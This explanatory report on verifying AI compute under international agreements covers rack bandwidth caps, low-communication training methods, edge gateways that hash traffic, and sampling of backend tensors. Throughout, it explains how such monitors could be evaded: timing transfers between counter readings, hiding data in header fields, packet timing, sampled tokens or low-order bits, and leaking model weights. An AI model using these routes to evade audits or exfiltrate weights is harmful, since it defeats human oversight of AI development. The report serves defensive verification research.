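Removing the backend cables between racks is an attractive first step because an inspector can see that a cable is missing, but the frontend network has to stay and is also fast. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet port can send the same terabyte in 80 seconds, so the auditor also has to cap the remaining links in both directions.

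Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the principle on a cluster of two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, joined by one 100-gigabit link. Training two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 3.7 billion, generated an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the servers. Answering text queries generated about 10 kilobytes a second. They proposed either an alert or a hard limit at 1 megabyte a second, plus a second alert if more than 2 gigabytes passed in an hour.

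The hourly alert covers a weakness in the first alert. The software read the network counters every 15 seconds, but a burst of gradients lasts milliseconds, so an operator that knew the schedule might fit its transfers between readings. It could not hide the accumulated volume this way. A hard limit avoids the problem because it blocks any traffic above the permitted rate.

The proposed bandwidth limit is too low for bigger machines. By the proposal's estimate, a 72-GPU unit serving a large model needs 1.4 MB/s, which is more than the limit that worked for two-GPU servers. An auditor would have to set the limit according to the size and speed of the hardware behind it.

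In the prototype, the monitoring software also ran on the operator's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fool. They present it as a confidence-building measure within one country. An audit between rivals would need equipment that the operator cannot alter to enforce the bandwidth limit. Amodo has taken a step in that direction with a prototype that uses separate network processors to limit the bandwidth of individual trays of servers.

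### Training that communicates rarely

The main threat to bandwidth limits comes from legitimate research on training a model across machines in different places with only slow connections between them. In the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of steps. The groups then exchange only the net change to each copy since the last exchange, average these changes and continue training from the result.

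Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to evade detection by having their two servers exchange data only every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alert still caught the run easily, because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s. But they made no effort to hide the spikes. Streaming DiLoCo, a variant from 2025, flattens them by exchanging parts of the model at different times. Under a hard bandwidth limit, the total volume determines how long the transfers take. At 1 MB/s, 100 gigabytes takes 28 hours, while the ordinary run would have needed about an hour and a half to move its 10 terabytes at 2 GB/s.

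More recent methods also compress the exchange. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes, at low precision. It matched ordinary training in a controlled comparison with 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model that exchanged updates every 50 steps. In a far larger test, 20 groups of machines used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold relative to four bytes per parameter.

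That compression shrinks a trillion-parameter model's update from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which takes 46 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. If each step takes ten seconds, the rack computes for five minutes between exchanges. Five minutes of training therefore takes 51 minutes, about ten times as long as it would without the exchange.

In general, the slowdown is 1 + *B*/(*CHt*), where *B* is the size of the compressed update, *C* is the cap, *H* is the number of steps between exchanges and *t* is the length of a step. The following values (own calculations) keep the ten-second step:

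| Exchange | Slowdown at 100 MB/s | At 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, one byte per parameter | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold | 1.9 | 10 | 92 |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 146-fold | 1.3 | 3.7 | 28 |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

A tenfold slowdown is weak protection at a large site, because it leaves 200,000 GPUs with the training power of 20,000, still enough for Parshall's two-year run. If the operator could lengthen the interval to 500 steps without harming the model, a cap of 10 MB/s would barely slow training. A cap of 1 MB/s would slow it more, but would also be too low for ordinary text traffic from a 72-GPU rack.

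An operator may not be able to do this well at frontier scale, for several reasons. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 2,800 racks of 72, and nobody has shown that averaging so many separately trained copies works as well as averaging 20. The longer the copies train separately, the more their changes conflict. Covenant-72B reached roughly the level of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, but no identical model was trained in the ordinary way for comparison, so it is unclear how much the method reduced quality. Each rack would also need enough memory for the whole model and the optimizer's running averages, which usually take up more memory than the weights.

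The estimate also favors the operator because it counts only what each rack sends. Downloading the updates of 19 others separately would take each rack over 14 hours at 10 MB/s instead of 46 minutes. Machines elsewhere in the building could average the updates first and send back one compressed result, but the second compression discards more information.

Other assumptions in this estimate favour the auditor. A rack could process more text per step, which would lengthen each step to 100 seconds and cut the slowdown to about two. It could also keep computing while it sends the previous update, as Streaming DiLoCo is designed to allow. The tenfold figure is therefore a rough illustration, and progress in this field could reduce it within the lifetime of an agreement.

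Some training needs little communication. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so most of the work is inference. An operator could generate the attempts on capped racks, send them out as text, and compute the updates on a small hidden cluster. Sending all the new weights of a trillion-parameter model back would take 28 hours per rack. But LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and if these came to 1% of the model, they would arrive in 17 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and LoRA for later study. Since much of recent AI progress has come from reinforcement learning, this may be a bigger gap than DiLoCo.

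### The price for permitted work

A bandwidth cap cannot distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, so it suits machines that the operator has declared for inference only. Researchers' experiments take up a large share of AI computing, and many would need a part of the site without a cap. The auditor would have to rely on other evidence there.

Among inference jobs, video caused little trouble in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. Although the files are large, each five-second clip took so much computing that they left the server at long intervals. Images used more bandwidth. One picture every two seconds produced about 700 kilobytes a second, close to the limit of 1 MB/s. At the same rate per GPU as that four-GPU cluster, 72 GPUs would produce around 13 MB/s, which is over the 10 MB/s cap, and newer chips are faster than the A100. Stronger image compression or a higher cap would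 help, but a cap of 100 MB/s slows the Covenant-style run only to about half its uncapped speed.

Incoming video could be harder to accommodate. AI agents that operate a computer by watching its screen take in a steady stream of images, and a bandwidth limit generous enough for that stream would also let in new model weights.

Loading a model is an unavoidable exception to the bandwidth limit. A one-terabyte model takes the same 28 hours to enter a capped rack as a one-terabyte gradient takes to leave it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest permitting rare bursts, or loading models through a server that the auditor trusts and that passes on only approved weights. The trusted server is safer, because permitting rare bursts would also help an operator whose training communicates that way. It also fits with proposals to wipe the racks' memory periodically and reload approved weights.

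The most awkward case, which their test left out, is the KV cache that passes from the chips that process a prompt to the chips that generate the answer. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 two-byte values in each of 61 layers, so its cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, roughly 35,000 times the size of the token itself (own calculation from the published dimensions). The cache for a 10,000-token conversation is about 700 megabytes, and moving it through a 10 MB/s cap would take 70 seconds, longer than most users would wait.

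The operator could rewrite its software so that the cache never leaves a rack, or the auditor could put the bandwidth cap around a group of racks, called a pod. DeepSeek's prompt and answer units would together fit into three 72-GPU racks, so a cap around a pod of that size would hinder inference very little. But it would also let the operator train freely within the pod, which is a serious gap if the pods are as large as Google's.

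### What the number of bytes can prove

A bandwidth cap in tamper-proof hardware sets a firm upper bound on how much data can leave a rack. At 10 MB/s, the bound is 864 gigabytes a day, whatever the operator's software does. It covers only the capped links, and an operator could exploit any link left out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, for example, monitored the main network connection and the links inside the server, but not the management network that administrators use.

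The combined limit for a site is also much looser than the limit for one rack. At 10 MB/s each, 2,800 racks can together send 28 gigabytes a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in 36 seconds. Protecting weights from theft needs a separate limit where traffic leaves the site, and Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth for that purpose.

Low traffic doesn't show that the chips were idle or that they did what the operator declared, since a small model could be training inside one rack. The auditor also can't tell which model answered, or whether an approved one did forbidden work. A byte count helps check for large undeclared training runs (subgoal 2.A) but gives almost no evidence about whether the declared work happened (1.A).

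In return, the auditor doesn't need to see anything confidential. All the traffic can stay encrypted, and a count of encrypted bytes contains no prompts, weights or algorithms. The count still reveals a little, because the size of the initial transfer shows roughly how big the model is, and the daily rise and fall of traffic shows how much customers use it. Hourly or daily totals would reveal less than 15-second readings, but they would delay the alarm.

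Encryption also hides what the operator used its allowance for. If an encrypted picture and an encrypted piece of a model update are the same size, they add the same amount to the count. To tell them apart later, the auditor needs evidence tied to the content, such as hashes recorded at the edge of the data centre.

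## Recording everything at the data-centre edge

Instructions and results have to cross the edge of the data centre over a few fibres, at rates that ordinary network equipment can record in full. Users also tolerate a few milliseconds of delay there, so the recording equipment can delay packets and rewrite parts of them. Doing the same on the links between GPUs would slow them too much, so the edge is the most practical place to hash all the traffic instead of a sample.

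### One packet's path through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues designed a recorder for this position, called the Secure Gateway Device. A user's prompt arrives encrypted at the router that connects the data centre to the outside world, including the company's other sites. A server behind the router decrypts it, and the readable packet then enters the Secure Gateway Device, which sits between that server and the switches that lead to the GPU servers.

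A packet consists of a payload, here the text of the prompt, and headers, which contain the delivery address and the information needed to reassemble a split message. Some header fields have no single correct value. For example, the sending computer picks a port number and a starting sequence number, and the receiver accepts whatever it gets. A sender could use such fields to hide information outside the payload, so the device overwrites them and sets all padding to zero. It also keeps a table of old and new values, at about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program. Engineers call such a device an active warden.

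The new values have to be random, because an outsider who could predict sequence numbers might hijack connections. But a party that controlled the random numbers could hide information in those instead. The design therefore uses a coin-flip protocol. The operator's and the auditor's number generators each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is random if at least one side chose at random. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number. The generators prepare a long list of these values in advance, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip.

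The device then hashes only the payload, so the operator can reproduce the hash later without having archived the headers.

The timing of packets can also carry information, so the device buffers them and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link, the buffer needs only 125 megabytes of memory (own calculation). Cankaya and colleagues consider the order of packets from different connections a bigger problem than the gaps between them, because the operator controls all the outgoing traffic. They propose that the device sort connections into a fixed order and send the same number of packets for each one in every window. When a connection has nothing to send, the device sends filler packets instead, which uses some extra bandwidth.

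The prompt then continues to a server, and the answer returns by the same route. A large site would probably need many of these devices, perhaps one per pod, because tracking every connection on one device would take too much memory.

Some data centres keep traffic encrypted all the way to the server. There, the device hashes the encrypted payload, and the operator stores the keys so that the checking computers can read the traffic later. This doesn't work with hardware designed to hide the keys even from the operator, such as NVIDIA's confidential-computing products. Cankaya notes that most leading AI hardware does not yet encrypt its internal traffic in this way, but NVIDIA plans to extend the feature.

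### Optical splitters instead of a trusted chip

The auditor needs to be sure that the gateway hashes everything correctly, and the operator needs to be sure that it sends the auditor only hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would satisfy them, but nobody knows how to make one for two rival states. An attacker can alter a chip during manufacture without adding any components, and a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others concluded that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

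The Secure Gateway Device avoids the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The auditor supplies the hash processor, and the operator checks the processor's output through the splitter on the outgoing fibre. If the processor included part of a prompt or a model in its output, the operator would see bits that did not match its own hashes.

A malicious processor might still send correct hashes with a hidden signal in their timing or in some property of the light. So the operator adds a device that receives the hashes, converts them to electrical signals and resends them at regular intervals using a new laser. The auditor has no reason to trust this device, since it could change or drop hashes. A second splitter after the device therefore returns a copy of its output to the auditor's hash processor, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

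| Equipment | Whose side relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Auditor | Recomputes the hashes from the original traffic |
| Retiming device for the hashes | Operator | Compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number generators | Each side relies on its own | Both commit before either reveals |
| Header cleaning | Neither | Both compare the new header values with the jointly generated list |

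All the operator's communication with its own servers passes through equipment that the auditor helped to install. The operator also worries that this equipment might alter the traffic, for instance to corrupt training data. Splitters before and after the gateway would let the operator compare the two streams to check for changes.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but these are far easier to inspect than a chip. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If both sides can swap components at short notice, either can also take a splitter away to a laboratory.

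A splitter only copies light, so it reveals a leak but can't stop it. Each side therefore relies on the other's fear of exposure. The two sides also need a way to raise the alarm when their devices disagree, and a hostile state must not be able to silence it or use it to smuggle out information. Cankaya lists this as an open problem. Cankaya and colleagues say that the whole arrangement still needs testing. They have run the traffic cleaning only as a Python simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, a twentieth of the speed needed for one busy pod.

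### A day's traffic

Cankaya estimated the traffic of the 256-GPU reference pod from figures that DeepSeek published for its own servers. If 6 of the 32 servers process prompts and the other 26 each generate 14,800 tokens a second, the pod produces about 385,000 output tokens a second. A token is only a few characters long, but a chatbot that displays its answer word by word usually sends each token in its own package, which repeats the model's name, the request number and other details. Cankaya allows 250 bytes for each package, so the pod sends 385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits. About 780 such pods send 600 gigabits a second, which would fit on six 100-gigabit links.

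Incoming text adds less than 2%. The six prompt servers take in more tokens than the other 26 put out, about 442,000 a second, but each prompt arrives in one piece, so it has only a single package around it.

These rates determine how much the two sides have to store. The following daily totals are own calculations from Cankaya's figures, with four bytes for a bare token and one hash for every 150 packets:

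| What is stored | One pod, per day | 780 pods, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in their packages | 8.3 terabytes | 6.5 petabytes |
| Answers as bare tokens | 133 gigabytes | 104 terabytes |
| Prompts as plain text | 153 gigabytes | 119 terabytes |
| Hashes of the answers | 7 gigabytes | 5.5 terabytes |

More than 98% of the outgoing log is packaging. The operator could store just the tokens and rebuild the packages when the auditor asks for them, which would cut the log of answers by a factor of about 60. The prompts would then take up more space than the answers. But a hash matches only if every bit is right, so the operator would have to reproduce exactly the wording of each package and how the network software split the text into packets. Ordinary network software does not split a stream the same way each time, but Cankaya refers to unpublished research in which custom software did,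 across several machines.

The storage estimate in Cankaya and colleagues' paper is 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs, based on 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and 200 bytes per package. The pod estimate implies about 1,500 tokens a second per GPU and 250 bytes per package, or some 1,190 petabytes a year for the same number of GPUs. The totals are close because the lower token rate nearly offsets the larger package size, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Both estimates also take their token rates from DeepSeek's reports.

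Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of a year's storage at €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site, assuming a 28-terabyte hard disk costs €500. By the same method, a year of packaged traffic from the 200,000-GPU reference site would need about 85,000 disks, costing about €42 million, while bare tokens and prompts would need 2,900 disks, costing €1.5 million (own calculations). These figures cover only the disks. The operator would also have to pay for the machines that hold them, electricity, replacements and at least one spare copy.

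Storing everything also conflicts with what some AI companies promise their customers. Cankaya mentions that privacy-focused providers protect users by keeping no logs or by deleting data at once. An operator under audit would have to keep every prompt and answer for as long as the agreement required. That archive would be a target for theft and court orders even if the auditor never read any of it. Whether keeping so much data is legal would depend on the country.

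The largest uncertainty is the volume of traffic other than text. Cankaya tested a fast image generator on H100 GPUs and found that it produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. Packaging already makes the text about 60 times larger, so a site that made only images would fill its log about five times faster than the table suggests. Sending a one-terabyte model to another site would add little to 6.5 petabytes a day, but splitting a training run between two sites could add a lot, because its gradients would cross the edge. Cankaya has found no public data on the mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre.

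### Cheap taps and expensive surroundings

To allow for this uncertainty, Cankaya priced taps for 100 times the estimated traffic, or 60 terabits a second. The main component is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. One mid-range FPGA can hash 400 gigabits a second using less than a quarter of its capacity. The estimate covers about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, about 0.01% of the site's $9.3 billion cost.

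Without the hundredfold margin, two FPGAs and four transceivers could handle the text traffic for about $12,000. Putting one FPGA and two transceivers in every pod would cost $4.6 million, or 0.05% of the site's cost (own calculations). The arrangement hardly affects the budget, so the designers can choose whichever is most secure and reliable.

The margin applies only to the taps, however. If the edge carried 100 times the expected traffic and the operator had to keep it all for a year, the disks would cost about €4.2 billion, roughly half the cost of the entire site. Much of that traffic might be repeated files that the operator could store once, but nobody can say how much without measuring it. The storage estimate therefore depends far more on the unknown mix of traffic than the parts estimate does.

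The $885,000 also buys only equipment for reading packets and hashing them. It leaves out:

- header cleaning, the coin-flip generators, the operator's retiming device and spare units
- storage, and the computers that check the records
- design work, security testing, installation and repairs
- guards, inspectors and the physical measures that stop data from bypassing the taps.

The last of these could cost far more than the taps. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at how information might leave a data centre by other physical routes, such as radio waves, sound or power cables. Its remedies include metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors. For a unit of eight NVIDIA racks, the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. If each of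 the 780 reference pods needed the same sum, the total would be $27 million to $117 million, at least 30 times the estimate for the taps (own calculation). An auditor interested only in the edge could enclose the whole building instead, but would then have to inspect a much larger boundary.

MIRI's figures come from a three-week review of published research and assume mass production. The price of the power-cable filters is the main uncertainty, because manufacturers mostly make them by hand and to order. The estimate excludes staff, who would soon cost more than the taps. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, who would cost $1 million a year at $100,000 each. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

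Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a first demonstration in a few months, with one server that answers prompts, one gateway and one server for checking. They expect salaries to cost more than the parts.

### Delay and outages

The gateway's buffers would delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds in each direction, about as long as a model takes to produce one token. A 500-token answer at 30 milliseconds per token takes 15 seconds, and the gateway would add at most 0.2 seconds. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer, because the servers work on the next token while the gateway holds the previous one.

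The delay would affect AI agents more. An agent running outside the data centre might call the model a thousand times in a row, using each answer to decide on the next request. The delays would add between 20 and 200 seconds to its task. That is still a small increase if each call takes several seconds, and operators could avoid it by running the agent's software inside the monitored area.

An outage is more serious, because the gateway is the only connection between a pod and its users. Cankaya assumes that a pod sells 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million, or $100,000 worth. At the 385,000 tokens a second used for the traffic estimate, the pod would produce only 33 billion tokens a day, worth about $67,000. The whole site would earn $52 million a day on the same assumptions, or $36,000 a minute. If a fault cut off the entire site, the lost sales would exceed the $885,000 price of the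 taps after 25 minutes (own calculations). Real losses would be smaller, since few sites run at full capacity and sell every token. But duplicate equipment still pays for itself by preventing a single short outage, and separate gateways for each pod would limit the loss from one failure to about $46 a minute.

The operator and the auditor have to agree on what happens when a gateway fails. The operator would like traffic to continue over a bypass, but that would leave a gap in the record, and an operator could arrange for failures at convenient times. If the traffic stops instead, the record remains complete, but the operator loses money and its customers lose service. A spare gateway that also records everything would let the operator keep working without creating a gap.

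### What stock exchanges already do

Stock exchanges have used similar recorders for years. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which uses 60 devices from the American company Arista to copy, timestamp and store the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange. European financial rules require such timestamped records. Commercial taps of this type handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second, which is more than enough for a pod's edge traffic, and are used in an industry where a few microseconds can decide who makes a profit.

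The exchanges also have to deal with traders who place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about demand. In 2013 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission made Panther Energy Trading and its owner pay $2.8 million for this practice. Regulators need complete records to prove such a case, because the pattern only appears when they compare many orders placed and withdrawn within moments.

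But the exchange owns the network and does not want to help a dishonest trader. In an AI audit, the suspect owns the building, the cables and the computers, and may have help from a state's intelligence services. The exchange can also read everything it records, while the AI auditor may keep only hashes. A trader has to commit the offence in the orders themselves, which the exchange understands, whereas an AI operator could send answers that look normal but hide something in details that nobody usually checks.

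The financial precedent therefore supports the claim that taps can reliably copy and timestamp all the traffic, but it offers little evidence about the harder parts of the gateway. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a reprogrammed network switch. They assumed that one trusted party controlled the device. Cankaya knows of no warden built into the circuits of an FPGA, which would be harder to attack, and no commercial FPGA product that hashes traffic at full speed.

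Long-term storage has weaker precedents. Until May 2026, US federal rules required civilian agencies at the highest level of security logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The government then replaced this rule with a more selective one. The AI proposals involve keeping the traffic for a year or more.

### How much could still get out

Records made at the data-centre edge constrain the export of undeclared results, but not the computation itself. Baker and colleagues warn that taps this far from the chips capture less of the chips' activity, which may make the evidence less valuable.

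Controlling what enters the site would be much harder than controlling what leaves it, because users can type anything and an instruction for a secret job could look like an ordinary prompt. The auditor therefore concentrates on outgoing traffic, most of which should follow from the recorded inputs and the declared software. The exceptions are values such as temperatures, fan speeds and precise times, which servers report and the auditor can't confirm. Cankaya proposes reporting them less often, rounded and in fixed formats. The operator's engineers would then have less information for finding faults, a drawback that none of the estimates include.

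To judge how much leakage matters, Cankaya considers a site with 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens a second. Exporting 0.1% of that output, the work of 100 GPUs, means moving 100,000 tokens a second, or 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second at 16 to 32 bits per token. Cankaya guesses that about 100 bits a second could still leak after all the controls, some 16,000 to 32,000 times less than that export would need. Nobody has measured this on real traffic. Cankaya describes the underlying numbers as informed guesses at best and calls their uncertainty the most important unknown about edge taps.

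The guess also depends on re-running, which does not yet work well enough. Numerical differences between GPUs prevent it from confirming every token exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Rinberg and colleagues' experiments that about 0.1 bits of hidden information could remain in each token. A site with 200,000 GPUs producing 400 million tokens a second could therefore leak 40 megabits a second, enough for a thief to take a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer.

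For the 100,000-GPU site in Cankaya's example, 0.1 bits per token amounts to 10 megabits a second. Getting down to 100 bits a second would require a reduction by a factor of 100,000, to a millionth of a bit per token (own calculation). Only nearly exact re-running could achieve this. The following own calculations show how much difference it would make, using 16 bits per token and a model of 70 gigabytes:

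| Leakage | Text exported per day | Time to export the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 megabits a second | 216 billion tokens | 4 hours |
| 1.6 megabits a second | 8.6 billion tokens | 4 days |
| 5 kilobits a second | 27 million tokens | 3.5 years |
| 100 bits a second | 540,000 tokens | 177 years |

Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could also reduce the leakage directly. For each token, the server would send the gateway about 50 candidates with their probabilities. The gateway would add a little noise, enough to mask the numerical differences between GPUs, and choose one. They estimate that the exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to compute the token. Nobody has shown that the answers would remain as good.

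*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a gateway that records commitments to encrypted traffic, and a way to measure leakage. The auditor picks an output at random, and the operator has to show how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. A better prediction leaves less room for other information in the output. An output to which the computation gives a probability *p* contains −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of surprise, so a token with a probability of 99.9% leaves only about 0.0014 bits unexplained. The auditor can report this number even when re-running the computation doesn't reproduce the output exactly, and the two sides could agree on a limit for it.

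Limiting leakage to 100 bits a second would rule out a secret chatbot service and the theft of a large model, but it would still let out 540,000 tokens a day, or about 400,000 English words. A hidden group of AI agents doing forbidden research could report its conclusions in far less than that. The physical defences might also leak more than the gateway. MIRI's design allows a few kilobits a second through all other routes together, so reducing the gateway's leakage to 100 bits a second would bring little benefit unless leakage through those routes was reduced as well.

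Some results don't have to leave the site while the audit is in force. An operator could train a forbidden model, keep it on disks inside the site and start using it openly after withdrawing from the agreement. The edge records might contain no trace of the training. To detect this training, the auditor needs evidence of what the chips were doing, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the backend network.

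## Backend traffic between pods

A training run that exports nothing still has to read data, save its progress and, if it is too big for one pod, exchange gradients with other pods. All of this traffic normally passes over the backend network. Cankaya and colleagues point out that taps there can copy the tensors, the arrays of numbers the GPUs are working on.

Backend traffic is hard to record because of its volume. The reference pod sends less than 1 gigabit a second to the outside world, but its storage links can carry 25,600 and its links to other pods 204,800. Cankaya proposes that taps on the storage network hash everything while the operator keeps the originals. On the compute network, taps would record the content of a tiny random sample.

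### Hashing all storage traffic

Servers load models from the storage system, and training runs read datasets from it and save checkpoints to it. If the auditor has a hash and a time for every block of this traffic, the operator must be able to name and produce the file that each block belongs to. An undeclared model or a checkpoint from a secret run would leave hashes that match no declared file.

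Each reference pod has 128 storage ports of 200 gigabits a second, or 25.6 terabits in total. Taps built for that peak would be idle most of the time. DeepSeek reported that traffic in its own storage system peaked at about 40 gigabytes a second but averaged 3. Cankaya assumes that a pod uses 6% of its capacity on average, and sizes the taps for 12%, about 3 terabits a second. Several pods would share a bank of hashing chips, so one pod could still load a model at full speed while the others were quiet.

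In return, the operator must not fill all its storage links at once. This is a minor restriction. With this limit, if every server in every pod loaded a one-terabyte model at the same moment, loading would take about 83 seconds instead of 10 (own calculation). The taps can show whether the operator keeps to the limit.

In the main text, Cankaya prices these taps at 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost, but the appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75%. The list of parts seems to explain the difference. Three to six hashing chips cost $15,000 to $30,000 per pod, and receivers for 64 links cost another $20,000 to $30,000. Together they cost $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3% to 0.5% of a $12 million pod, which matches the main text's figure.

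Some sites would also have to replace transceivers on one stretch of the storage network, because splitters don't work well on the cheaper kind of optical link. This adds about $40,000, bringing the total with the cheaper receivers to $75,000 to $90,000, or 0.6% to 0.75%. The appendix gives this range as the price before replacement, but the individual costs add up to it only if replacement is included. For the 780-pod site, the taps would cost $27 million to $47 million without new transceivers and about $59 million to $70 million with them.

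### Block size and retention

The auditor also has to choose how much data each hash covers. A single hash over a long stream would be too slow, because one hashing circuit handles only about 34 gigabits a second and must process the bits in order. About 90 circuits working on separate blocks could keep up with 3 terabits a second. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing work on proprietary models, uses the same method on GPUs. It cuts each tensor into chunks, hashes them in parallel and then hashes the list of results.

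At 6% of capacity, a pod moves 16.6 petabytes to and from storage each day. The following log sizes are own calculations, with 32 bytes per hash:

| Data per hash | Log for one pod, per day | Log for 780 pods, per day | Hashes for a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobytes | 8.3 terabytes | 6.5 petabytes | 16 million |
| 1 megabyte | 530 gigabytes | 410 terabytes | 1 million |
| 100 megabytes | 5.3 gigabytes | 4.1 terabytes | 10,000 |
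| 10 gigabytes | 53 megabytes | 41 gigabytes | 100 |

With small blocks, the auditor can tell which part of a file is wrong, and the operator can prove one part without producing the rest. A single lost bit in a 10-gigabyte block prevents the whole block from matching. A server also reads pieces of many files at once, so unless the tap sorts the traffic by connection, a large block will contain a mixture of those pieces that the operator has to reconstruct in the right order.

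Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), recommend blocks of 16 to 64 kilobytes for a related purpose, letting the operator prove facts about the traffic between servers without revealing it. Each proof has to repeat the hashing of a whole block, so they estimate that moving from 64-kilobyte to one-megabyte blocks makes each proof take about 16 times as much computation. They also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which would shrink the auditor's log.

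The operator has to keep the originals for as long as the auditor may ask for them. If a pod produced 16.6 petabytes of new data a day, storing it would cost about €300,000 a day in disks, but much of the traffic consists of the same files moving repeatedly, and the operator needs only one copy of each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up 810 gigabytes. If a run of 100,000 steps saved the weights every 100 steps, the copies would fill 810 terabytes, or about €14,500 worth of disks (own calculation). Saving the optimizer's running averages too might multiply that by seven.

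Cankaya expects operators to be able to keep inference traffic, training data and some checkpoints indefinitely, but does not include KV caches in that list. At DeepSeek's 70 kilobytes per token, storing the cache for every prompt would require the reference pod to write about 2.7 petabytes a day. The operator could delete the caches once the auditor had chosen its samples, but the auditor would then have to choose within days. Recomputing a deleted cache would help only if the result matched the original bit for bit.

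Storage hashes also don't cover data that stays inside the servers. Once a declared model is in a server's memory, the operator can use it for undeclared work without reading it again. A secret training run can start from random numbers and generate its own data. It can also keep its checkpoints in memory or on drives inside the servers, so inspectors would have to remove or seal those drives.

### A random sample of the compute network

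Eight switches, each with 64 ports of 400 gigabits a second, connect the reference pod to the others. Their combined peak is 204.8 terabits a second, counting both directions, or about 2.2 exabytes a day. The disks to store one day of traffic at that rate would cost roughly €40 million, more than three times the price of the pod (own calculation). Real traffic is lower, but even at a twentieth of the peak, the disks would cost €2 million a day.

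The operator can't store that much either, so hashes alone would leave it with nothing to produce when the auditor asked. Cankaya therefore proposes to make every link observable but record very little:

1. A splitter on each of the pod's 256 outside links diverts some of the light. The auditor cannot use a splitter to alter the operator's data.
2. The diverted light goes to an optical selector, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder.
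3. The recorder captures short stretches, averaging about 20 gigabits a second, or 0.01% of the peak. On a 400-gigabit link it has to run only about a twentieth of the time.
4. The operator's software labels every transfer with the job, the type of tensor, the layer, and the training step or position in the text.
5. Later, the checking computers repeat the part of the declared job that the label names and compare the result with the recorded numbers.

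The operator has to send the label before it can know whether the selector is connected to that link, so it cannot limit honest labels to the transfers that the auditor will check. The label also has to appear often enough that even a short recording contains one. A 100-byte label in every megabyte would add 0.01% to the traffic.

Cankaya estimates $10,000 to $15,000 for the selector, based on the retail price of a smaller one, and $5,000 for the processor. With splitters and other parts, the sampler costs about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's price. For 780 pods that is about $20 million.

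This figure covers only the sampler's parts. Recording twenty gigabits a second produces 220 terabytes a day, enough to fill eight disks. The disks would cost more than the sampler after a week and about €1.4 million after a year, some 12% of the pod's price (own calculations). The auditor would have to delete most recordings within weeks or record less. Recording only outgoing traffic would be an easy way to halve the volume, because whatever enters one pod has left another. The 256 inputs of the proposed selector are enough for this.

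### What one captured tensor can prove

A recording of a tenth of a millisecond of traffic on a busy link contains 5 megabytes, or 2.5 million two-byte numbers. Their values depend on the model, the input and the stage of the calculation. For two unrelated sets of 2.5 million random numbers, a correlation of 1% would be about 16 standard deviations from the expected value of zero (own calculation). Cankaya calls such tensors "effectively unique" and notes that a slice of a KV cache can identify work on tens of thousands of tokens.

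Real tensors are less distinctive than random numbers. A model's gradients from different examples can resemble each other, so it may be easier to confirm which model was being trained than which examples were being used.

Keeping the numbers instead of a hash allows the match to be inexact. A rounding difference between two GPU runs makes a hash useless but barely changes a correlation. However, the recordings are as sensitive as the model itself, so they would have to stay in the operator's building.

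Tolerating small differences also creates a hidden channel. If the auditor ignored the last bit of every two-byte number, a pod sending at full speed could hide 800 gigabytes a second in those bits, enough to send a one-terabyte update in just over a second (own calculation). The hidden job would still need GPU time, but sampling its traffic might reveal nothing wrong. The auditor needs re-runs that reproduce every bit to close this channel.

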